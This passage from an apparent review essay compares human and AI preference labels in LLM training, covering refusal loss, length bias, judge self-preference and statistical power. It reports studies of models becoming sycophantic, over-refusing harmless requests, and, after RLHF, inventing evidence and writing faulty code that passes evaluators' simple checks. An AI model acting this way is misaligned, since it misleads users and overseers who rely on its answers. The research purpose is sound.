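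The arithmetic training in the last row rewarded only correct answers about greatest common divisors, which have nothing to do with safety. Both copies learned the task equally well, but surprisingly, both also refused less often afterward. Refusal can therefore drop during a later stage without preference labels that favor harmful answers.

UltraFeedback's AI-labeled pairs reduced refusal far more than the human votes did, but Lu and colleagues used about three times as many AI-labeled pairs, and the prompts and answers also differed. The table therefore doesn't show whether AI labels themselves reduce refusal more than human labels do.

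The order of the training text affected how much refusal was lost during DPO. In another test, two copies of the model were trained on the same safety text and filtered web text in opposite orders. Averaged over three sets of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell 21 points during DPO for the copy trained on the safety text last, and 36 points for the copy trained on it first.

It is less clear which features of the safety text were protective. Essays and guidelines about how AI should behave contained more explicit refusals than the safety text but gave no consistent protection. Synthetic educational text unrelated to safety gave some protection. After DPO, the refusal rate of the model copy trained on that text wasn't significantly different from that of the copy trained on the safety text.

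The protection also came with over-refusal. Lu and colleagues used OR-Bench, which contains toxic requests and harmless ones that look suspicious. During DPO, the safety copy's refusal rate fell 11.3 points less than the web copy's on the toxic requests and 13.5 points less on the harmless ones. The safety copy had kept more of its general tendency to refuse but was no better at distinguishing toxic requests from harmless ones. A separate classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were. The result was better on Pythia, another 1-billion-parameter model, where refusal of harmful requests fell 10.5 points for the safety copy and 25.3 for the web copy, and over-refusal was about 38% for both.

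For current models, the most important result is that the effect shrank quickly as earlier training grew. The safety text preserved 9.1 points of refusal when the model had already seen 49 billion tokens, about 3 points at 504 billion, and about 0.5 at 4 trillion. The 500 million tokens equaled 1% of earlier training at 49 billion tokens and about 0.01% at 4 trillion. Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter base model saw about 6 trillion tokens, so matching the 1% would take about 60 billion tokens of safety text. Lu and colleagues had 219 million such tokens and repeated them to fill the 500-million-token window.

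The more heavily trained model also needed less protection against losing refusals. After DPO, the version trained on web text last still refused 84.7% of the harmful requests in XSTest, so DPO can't have lowered that rate by more than about 15 points. The lightly trained model lost 52 points on the same test. The large losses in the main experiment therefore probably reflect the model's light training more than the effect DPO would have on a modern model. The much smaller increases in Olmo 3's unsafe rates are consistent with this.

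## Length, flattery and persuasion in the measured gains

A win rate doesn't show why a judge preferred an answer. People and LLM judges can both prefer an answer because it is longer, agrees with the user or sounds confident, so part of an increase in win rate may not come from more helpful answers.

### How much of the gain is length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of PPO's improvement came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on three kinds of preferences: human labels on answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical answers from Stack Exchange, and synthetic pairs (RLCD) in which a model wrote one answer to be helpful and one to be unhelpful.

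The team grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared the reward scores of SFT and PPO answers within each group. Length can't explain a gain within a group. The rest of the gain comes from the PPO model producing more answers in the longer, higher-scoring groups.

| Preference data | Average tokens, SFT to PPO | Reward gain explained by length | Win rate over SFT, ordinary PPO | Win rate over SFT, rewarded for length alone |
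|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (human labels) | 100 to 230 | 98% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack Exchange (upvotes) | 203 to 257 | 47% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (synthetic) | 59 to 94 | 73% | 63% | 64% |

For the last column, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores what the answer says:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

*L* is a target length. If *L* is 156 tokens, a 117-token answer scores 0.75 and a 156-token answer scores 1. With 500 test prompts, sampling error is about 4 points either way, so the formula did as well as the learned reward models.

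Length alone doesn't explain the preferences of the simulated AI annotators used as the judge. On WebGPT, the assistant trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave 141 tokens and won 48%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so that the model had to make its answers more descriptive to make them longer. Without the penalty, the win rate was 53%.

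Balancing the WebGPT pairs so that longer answers had no advantage lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The model had apparently learned little from those human labels except to favor longer answers.

We can't tell from the table whether human or synthetic labels favor length more, because the tasks differ and the Stack Exchange answers were already near the length limit. Lee and colleagues' matched experiment is better evidence. On summaries, correcting for length lowered the results for both kinds of labels by 12 points.

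### Length-controlled win rates

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, built a correction into a widely used test. They fit a regression to the LLM judge's past verdicts, which predicts the chance that a model's answer wins:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\Big(q + \varphi \tanh\big(\Delta / s\big) + d\Big)$$

Here *q* is the model's quality relative to the baseline model, Δ is how much longer its answer is, *s* is the standard deviation of those differences, and *d* adjusts for the instruction. The tanh function flattens out, so the hundredth extra sentence counts for less than the first. The length-controlled win rate is the average of the predictions with the middle term, the length term, set to zero.

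Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline, with *q* and *d* both zero, but its answers are one standard deviation longer and φ is 0.6. The middle term is then 0.6 × 0.76, or 0.46, so the model wins 61% of the time before the correction and 50% after it.

The uncorrected test was easy to game. A version of GPT-4 won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. The correction narrowed that range to between 41.9% and 51.6%, and raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The models that fell furthest in the rankings were open ones trained with RLHF, which suggests that some of their earlier success came from writing longer answers.

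The correction removes only length. A judge that likes lists or compliments will still reward them, and Chatbot Arena's voters may like them too.

### What human comparisons reward

Sycophancy is harder to correct for because agreeing with the user is often right. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) looked for it in 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a regression estimated how well each feature predicted the human choice.

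Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of whether it was preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthful answers were also more likely to be preferred.

The team then used 266 common misconceptions to test the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, which was trained on human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness. The model scored a persuasive, sycophantic answer that endorsed the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it favored the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. Crowd workers also usually preferred the explained correction, and they also became less reliable as the misconceptions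 got harder.

This was a severe test because the team had selected each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 attempts, and the workers couldn't look anything up. When the team used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased, but reinforcement learning against that model increased some kinds. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began.

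*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated warranted from unwarranted agreement. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points; the rest were ties. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right.

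When the user made a false claim about morals or relationships, more agreeable answers had a 23.4-point advantage in the Chatbot Arena dataset, a 3.4-point advantage in HH-RLHF and a 2.3-point disadvantage in Community Alignment. How much human labels favor flattery evidently depends on who is judging, which conversations they see and what the developers ask them.

Preference data may be less reliable for requests for personal advice. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,404 such requests from three preference datasets, including UltraFeedback, which was labeled by AI. The preferred answers were more emotionally validating and less directly worded than the rejected ones, but no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem.

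### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

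The small group of users who tried the update before its release liked it, and automatic evaluations looked good. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and went ahead because of the users' response.

This is a diagnosis rather than an ablation, because OpenAI published no results for the same update without the thumbs ratings. Thumbs ratings also differ from ordinary preference labels. A user rates one answer in their own conversation, perhaps about their own plans, while a paid labeler usually compares two answers under written guidelines. The episode is therefore good evidence that training on users' approval is risky, but weaker evidence that training on carefully collected comparisons is.

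### Wrong answers that convinced evaluators

An assistant can also win approval by making its mistakes harder to spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers from the same model before and after PPO. The model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice in one task, and wrote a program in the other. Evaluators had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

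| Task and source of the reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers they accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions; human verdicts on similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Story questions; Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs; the two simplest tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After training, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the answers, but the share that were correct barely rose. In the first row, evaluators ended up judging answers less accurately than chance. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. Its faulty programs were harder to read but passed the simple tests evaluators wrote.

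These figures need a serious caveat. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the reward models for the story task never saw the story. The model in training saw only the story's opening, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and could learn almost nothing except how to sound correct.

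Chandna and colleagues reran the training with Chatbot Arena votes, a newer Llama model, step-by-step reasoning and the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the other changes but without the full story, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two setups, so we don't know how persuasive the corrected model's remaining errors were.

The original experiment is best read as showing what happens when the reward can't verify that an answer is correct, which can happen with any kind of label. For the programming reward, Wen and colleagues used no human labels, only two easy tests chosen to imitate how people check code.

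### Sycophancy from neutral synthetic pairs

The strongest evidence on synthetic data comes from Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study had answered correctly, then used one of 11 challenges, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." The table shows how often Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, after different kinds of training, switched to a wrong answer when challenged.

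| Training added to Olmo 3's SFT model | Correct answers given up |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| DPO on all of Olmo 3's pairs | 31.6% |
| DPO on delta-learning pairs only | 35% |
| DPO on the same delta-learning pairs, reversed | 0.6% |
| DPO on GPT-judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| SFT on the chosen answers | 21.3% |

The paper's text gives the 35% figure, but its detailed results give 38.1%. The reversed pairs are a clean control because they contain the same prompts and answers with only the labels swapped. SFT on the chosen answers produced less than half of DPO's increase, so most of the effect came from the contrast between the paired answers.

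On this test, Qwen3-32B, which wrote the chosen answers in the delta-learning pairs, gave up 13.6% of its correct answers, and Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones, gave up 0.6%. After training, Olmo gave up correct answers more often than either. Similarly, Geng and colleagues' model went beyond its training answers in the test with headings.

Blank and colleagues trained students on 15 pairs of teacher models and found that the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate. For the Qwen pair, that logarithm is about 3.1. The fit isn't exact, since two Llama models with nearly equal rates, 26.3% and 24.2%, still produced a student that gave up 21.9% of its correct answers. Larger models in the study also tended to give up correct answers more often, so the ratio may partly reflect other differences between strong and weak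 models.

The pairs didn't look sycophantic. Only 4% were conversations with several turns, and none of those showed the assistant dropping a correct answer under pressure. An LLM judge found agreement with the user's position in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When just one of the two answers endorsed a false premise, that answer was chosen only 10.6% of the time. Filtering out the 60,000 pairs that a detection method rated most suspicious didn't reduce the sycophancy.

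The usual explanation for sycophancy is that the labels favor agreement. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benade and Procaccia, 2026), a reward model learns from such labels that "agreement is good", and training then amplifies the rule. Olmo's labels, however, didn't favor agreement, so a developer who checked them one at a time would have found nothing to fix.

Reversing the pairs isn't a remedy, since it also cut the model's accuracy on the full set of multiple-choice questions from 56.3% to 39.3%, partly because the model more often failed to give a readable answer. Using answers from many models may be a better option. Tülu 3's original DPO data, which GPT-4o judged, lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When the team kept the prompts but replaced the answers with ones from the two Qwen models, the rate rose to 27.0%. That change removed both the judge and the variety of models,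 so we can't tell which had lowered the rate.

### Sycophancy before preference training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Blame The Preferences* that most sycophancy is already present after SFT. They ran three sycophancy tests on Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3 after each stage of training. The preference stage raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Three of those four were in Olmo 3.

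Both studies found that Tülu 3 gave way to pushback less often after its preference stage and Olmo 3 more often. But Yang and colleagues measured an increase of only 3.3 points for Olmo 3, compared with 19 in the other study. The kind of pushback may explain the difference. Yang and colleagues used rebuttals that escalated to justifications and citations. When Blank and colleagues had the user name a specific wrong answer, Olmo's SFT model already gave way 97.5% of the time, and the DPO model 96.7%. DPO made the model give way more often to vague doubt, so a test that uses only strong pressure will miss much of its effect.

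### When an AI does the judging

LLM judges can favor flattery more than people do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a model to make answers more flattering while changing as little else as possible. People preferred the flattering version about 50% of the time, while three commercial LLM judges preferred it about 75% to 85% of the time. With 100 pairs, the sampling error on the human figure is about 10 points, so the difference is almost certainly real. The judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

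The instructions to a judge can have a similar effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write scoring rubrics for 20 values, including supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The team trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against each rubric and, separately, against one that stressed the opposite value. After 1,000 steps, models trained on the original rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposite ones. The original rubrics produced more inappropriate agreement for all 20 values, but the team had picked values likely to cause it. With randomly chosen values, the difference went in both directions.

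Human and AI labels can both make an assistant more sycophantic, so replacing people with AI doesn't remove the problem. Human labels do it when raters or users reward agreement they should have marked down. Synthetic data can do it through the judge's preferences, the wording of its rubric, or a difference between the models that wrote the answers, which may not be visible in the pairs themselves. It isn't clear which source causes more sycophancy, because none of these studies trained one assistant on human labels and another on AI labels for the same answers and then compared how often each gave in to users.

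## Why the studies often cannot separate the signals

Most of the measured differences between human and AI labels are only a few points, and most of the tests are too small to measure them reliably. Larger tests would leave other problems unsolved. Many AI judges were trained on human preferences, the model that supplied the labels sometimes also scores the results, and the best human data is private.

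### How many comparisons a small difference takes

A win rate measured on one set of prompts would come out slightly differently on another set of the same kind. The standard error describes how large that variation typically is. For a true win rate near 50% on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, it is about 1.8 points:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{805}} \approx 0.018$$

Sharma and colleagues report standard errors of about 1.75 points for their win rates. About 95% of the time, a measured win rate will be within two standard errors, or 3.5 points, of the true one.

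Suppose people really prefer one assistant's answers to another's 52% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting that preference takes this many independent comparisons:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{0.02^2} \approx 4{,}900$$

The 1.96 is how many standard errors a result must be from 50% to count as statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The 0.84 is how many more standard errors the true win rate must be from 50% for 80% of experiments to reach significance. With 805 prompts, only about one experiment in five would detect a true win rate of 52%, and the rate would have to be about 55% for four in five to detect it.

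Many studies compare each assistant with the same older model and then subtract one win rate from the other. Both win rates have sampling error. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is 2.5 points, and detecting a 2-point difference takes about 9,800 prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analyzing the difference between the two assistants on each question instead. Two assistants tend to do well on the same prompts, so some of the sampling error cancels out. If the correlation between their results is 0.5, about 4,900 prompts are enough.

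Published error bars may also be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a recent finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. Counting several ratings of the same answer as separate tests is one way to produce this error. If three raters always agreed, the second and third would add no information, but counting all three would make the standard error 42% too small. *evalci* (2026) reanalyzes a public comparison of many models and finds that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking aren't significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

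### Four answers out of 436

Low unsafe rates depend on very few answers. SORRY-Bench has 440 requests, but Latif and colleagues used only 436 of them for Olmo 3 because of a loading error. An unsafe rate of 3.0% means 13 unsafe answers out of 436, and 3.9% means 17. A study would need about 6,500 requests per model to have an 80% chance of telling these two rates apart.

The Instruct SFT model got both of these rates in two runs with the same settings. Both runs took the most probable token at each step, which should give the same text every time, but only 63% of the answers matched exactly. The finished Instruct model also scored 3.9%, so on this benchmark it differs from the SFT model no more than the SFT model's two runs differ from each other. The increase on AILuminate, about 60 answers out of 1,200, is much harder to explain as variation between runs.

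Latif and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tried to make VibeThinker-3B safer with GRPO. The trained model's unsafe rate was 3.0 points higher than the original model's in one test, but 5.5 points lower in a second test of the same two models. So they sampled eight answers to each request for their main results.

### Why a tie doesn't show equality

Lee and colleagues report that evaluators preferred the human-label and AI-label assistants equally, meaning that the win rate was not significantly different from 50%. This doesn't rule out a difference too small for the test to detect. If 700 comparisons gave exactly 50%, the true win rate could easily be anywhere from 46% to 54%. On summaries, correcting for length lowered the AI-label assistant's win rate in the direct comparison from 50% to 47%, which may well be chance but could also reflect a small advantage for human labels.

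In the same study, the assistant trained with the large AI labeler beat SFT 71% of the time, and the one trained with the small labeler beat it 68% of the time. The p-value for that difference was 0.07, which means that if the labelers were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large 7% of the time. This narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold, so the difference counts as not significant, but that doesn't show that the labelers were equally good.

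To show that two assistants are about equally good, researchers must decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the plausible range for the true difference lies entirely within that margin. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses such tests. Even if the assistants are exactly equal, researchers need about 2,400 comparisons for an 80% chance of success with a margin of 3 points either way, and about 5,400 with a margin of 2 points. The roughly 2,000 sets of answers in Lee and colleagues' whole study are probably too few to establish equality within 2 points, even with three raters for each set.

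### One trained model per arm

These calculations treat the trained assistants as fixed and ask only how they would do on other prompts. If a team trained an assistant again on the same data in a different order, it would get a slightly different assistant. The standard error of the gap between two arms should include this variation too:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{prompts}}^2 + \frac{2\sigma^2}{k}}$$

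Here σ is the standard deviation of the score across repeated training runs, and *k* is the number of runs in each arm. Suppose the gap is 5 points, the standard error from prompts is 2.5, and σ is 2. If the researchers ignore training variation, the gap appears to be two standard errors. With one run per arm, the true standard error is 3.8, so the gap is only 1.3 standard errors. Adding prompts doesn't reduce the error from training variation, because it shrinks only the first term.

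Most studies of preference labels don't measure σ, so their readers can't do this calculation. The repeated SFT runs for Tülu 3 suggest that σ can be small for one model and large for another.

A benchmark can also miss differences between runs. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and Brantley (2026) trained two small reward models for images and text on separate halves of the same data. The models tied on the main benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations.

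### Human preferences inside the AI judges

GPT-4 was trained with RLHF, so its labels may indirectly pass on human preferences. If an assistant trained on these labels performs as well as one trained on human labels, this shows that developers don't need to buy new human labels, but not that they can train good assistants without human preferences.

| AI judge | Where it was used | What is known of its own training |
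|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | UltraFeedback, AlpacaFarm, Sharma and colleagues' tests | RLHF |
| ChatGPT | "HRLAIF" | RLHF |
| GPT-4o | Tülu 3 | Balance of human and AI preference data not public |
| Nvidia's Qwen-based judge | Nemotron 3 Nano | Human comparisons from HelpSteer3 and Chatbot Arena, plus synthetic safety pairs |
| PaLM 2 | Lee and colleagues' matched experiment | Instruction tuning, no reinforcement learning |

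Given the last row, the ties Lee and colleagues found are more informative than they would have been with GPT-4 as the labeler. They suggest that a judge doesn't need RLHF to give useful labels. But instruction tuning can still pass on human preferences, since people may have written or chosen the example answers.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, went further by using a judge that had been through pretraining only. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for a set of labels that fit together. The model looks at all the other labeled examples and predicts each label in turn. The search tries to maximize this score:

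$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labeled examples}) \;-\; \text{contradictions}$$

Here *x_i* is an example, such as a question with two answers, *y_i* is its label, and α sets the balance between the two terms. For 100 labels, the sum is −10.5 if the model predicts each with 90% confidence, and −69.3 if the labels follow no pattern and it can only guess. Giving every example the same label would also make the labels easy to predict, so the second term penalizes contradictions, such as labeling A better than B and B better than A. The search starts from a few random labels, usually eight, then adds or changes one at a time, mostly keeping changes that raise the score.

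On a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, models trained on these labels predicted the majority view of four people better than models trained on crowd workers' labels. The crowd workers' training data had only one label per pair, so some of the advantage probably came from avoiding individual workers' random mistakes.

Wen and colleagues then used a version of the method to label 5,000 pairs with the pretrained Claude 4 Sonnet model. They trained one reward model on those labels and another on production-grade human labels, then used each reward model to train an assistant. The two assistants scored about the same on average. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety, and worse on mathematics and coding.

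This is the strongest evidence against the idea that AI labels work only because the judge went through RLHF. But the scores came from Claude 4 Opus's reward model, and if that model learned from human preferences, people still indirectly set the standard for both assistants. The experiment also used only 5,000 pairs, far fewer than Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons, so it doesn't show what a full-sized collection of human labels would add.

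In another test, the researchers made pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun, then asked the model which poem was better without telling it the rule. It did no better than chance. A pretrained model can apply ideas of quality that are common in its training text, but it can't infer an unusual preference without being given some information about it. A developer who wants an assistant with a particular character has to convey that preference through labels, examples or written rules.

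### Judges that favor their own students

An AI judge may also favor models trained on its own output. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this by having GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned separate copies of two base models on each set of answers, then had the three models that wrote the answers judge the fine-tuned models against each other.

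Their leakage score compares the win rate a student gets from its own teacher with the average of the rates it gets from both teachers in the pair:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_A - \bar{w}_A}{\bar{w}_A} + \frac{w_B - \bar{w}_B}{\bar{w}_B}\right)$$

Here *w_A* is student A's win rate when its own teacher judges, and *w̄_A* is its average win rate across the two teachers. If each student wins 60% of the time when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, both averages are 50% and the leakage is 20%.

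| Teachers who also judged | Leakage, Mistral-7B students | Leakage, Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

In the first two rows, the choice of judge would decide which student won. But both of those pairs include Gemini, and the third shows almost no leakage, so the effect may depend heavily on how different the two teachers are. The main experiment also had no human ratings. A teacher that favors short answers will both write and reward them, and the score doesn't show whether this reflects a mere stylistic habit or a reasonable view of quality.

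Leakage is a particular problem for Sharma and colleagues' main comparison, in which GPT-4 judged assistants trained on its own answers or labels. Repeating the experiment with Claude as teacher, critic and judge didn't remove the problem, because Claude was then judging assistants trained on its own output. Having Claude judge the assistants trained on GPT-4's output would have been a better check, and human evaluators would have been better still.

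Removing the models' names doesn't do much to stop AI judges from favoring their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tested answers to medical questions, every AI judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%. The judges also favored answers from other models in their own family by about the same amount. One possible reason is that judges prefer text they find easy to predict. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tests this by recording how probable each judge finds each response. A student model trained on a judge's own answers would probably write text that the judge finds easy to predict.

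The main objection to such results is that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) uses a trusted reference to determine which answer is really better, then splits the bias into two parts:

$$\text{bias} = (1 - a)\,u \;-\; a\,(1 - m)$$

Suppose the judge's own answer is better 70% of the time (*a*), and the judge picks it 40% of the time when it is worse (*u*) and 95% of the time when it is better (*m*). The judge then wrongly picks its own answer in 12% of all comparisons and wrongly rejects it in 3.5%, so it picks its own answer 78.5% of the time instead of 70%.

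Even those 12 points might come from guessing rather than favoritism. A judge that can't tell which of two answers to a hard question is better will pick its own about half the time. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites an analysis by Roytburg and colleagues that attributes about 90% of measured self-preference to this uncertainty. If that is right, most published figures for the bias are much too high. The remaining bias could still matter in a comparison decided by 2 or 3 points.

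AI judges also disagree for reasons unrelated to who wrote the answer. Latif and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge answers to SORRY-Bench. It rated 3.4% to 5.5% of answers unsafe for three leading commercial models, and 5.7% for the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Given the same answers, SORRY-Bench's own judge rated 17.0% to 23.2% unsafe for the commercial models and 13.1% for the small one. The small model therefore ranked as the least safe of the four under Haiku and the safest under SORRY-Bench's judge. Haiku didn't obviously favor its own family, since it rated GPT-5.5 safer than both Claude models.

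### What labels cost and what companies keep private

In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated that labeling a pair of summaries cost 67 cents with a human and 6 cents with GPT-4. The GPT-4 estimate covers reading each pair twice, once in each order. The human estimate excludes the cost of training annotators and the higher pay of experts. Lambert's prices for 2026 are at least a dollar for a human label and less than a cent for an AI label, which imply that the ratio has grown from about 11 to at least 100.

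Lambert calls a contract of about half a million dollars small. At his prices, that would buy between 50,000 and 500,000 human comparisons, or more than 50 million AI ones. The matched experiments gave both kinds of labeler the same pairs, which is the right way to compare labels one for one. But a developer with a fixed budget could buy far more AI labels than human ones. The larger number would reduce the effect of random mistakes but not of consistent ones.

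Leading laboratories still pay for human preference data despite those prices. Lambert writes that academic results generally favor substituting AI labels, while the industry sees human data as a "substantial moat", an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. Outsiders can't check whether human data gives that advantage, because no developer has released an open model with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets come closest. Vendors' standard contracts often forbid buyers from releasing what they make with the data. Many new teams don't use human data, so they produce no evidence about it.

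Spending doesn't prove that the data works, since a company may keep buying labels because its competitors do or because stopping feels riskier. Lambert thinks companies have probably wasted millions of dollars on datasets that never reached a final model. In a typical six-week contract, teams throw out much of the early data and hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week, which doesn't always happen. Much of the spending on human data also now goes to prompts and hard tasks rather than preference labels.

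Still, the spending is some evidence that human labels help, because these companies can run ablations that outsiders can't and have a strong financial reason to stop paying for labels that do nothing. Companies also collect comparisons of their own latest model's answers, under detailed instructions that they can revise from week to week. Public studies have mostly used older crowd-worker labels on other models' answers, and have often tested only chat. AI labels could therefore match the public data and still fall short of the companies' data. Lambert notes that nobody has studied whether human data gives developers finer control over a product or an assistant's personality, where he suspects its value may lie.

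The Claude 4 Sonnet experiment, a rare published comparison from a leading laboratory, found no average advantage for the production-grade human labels.
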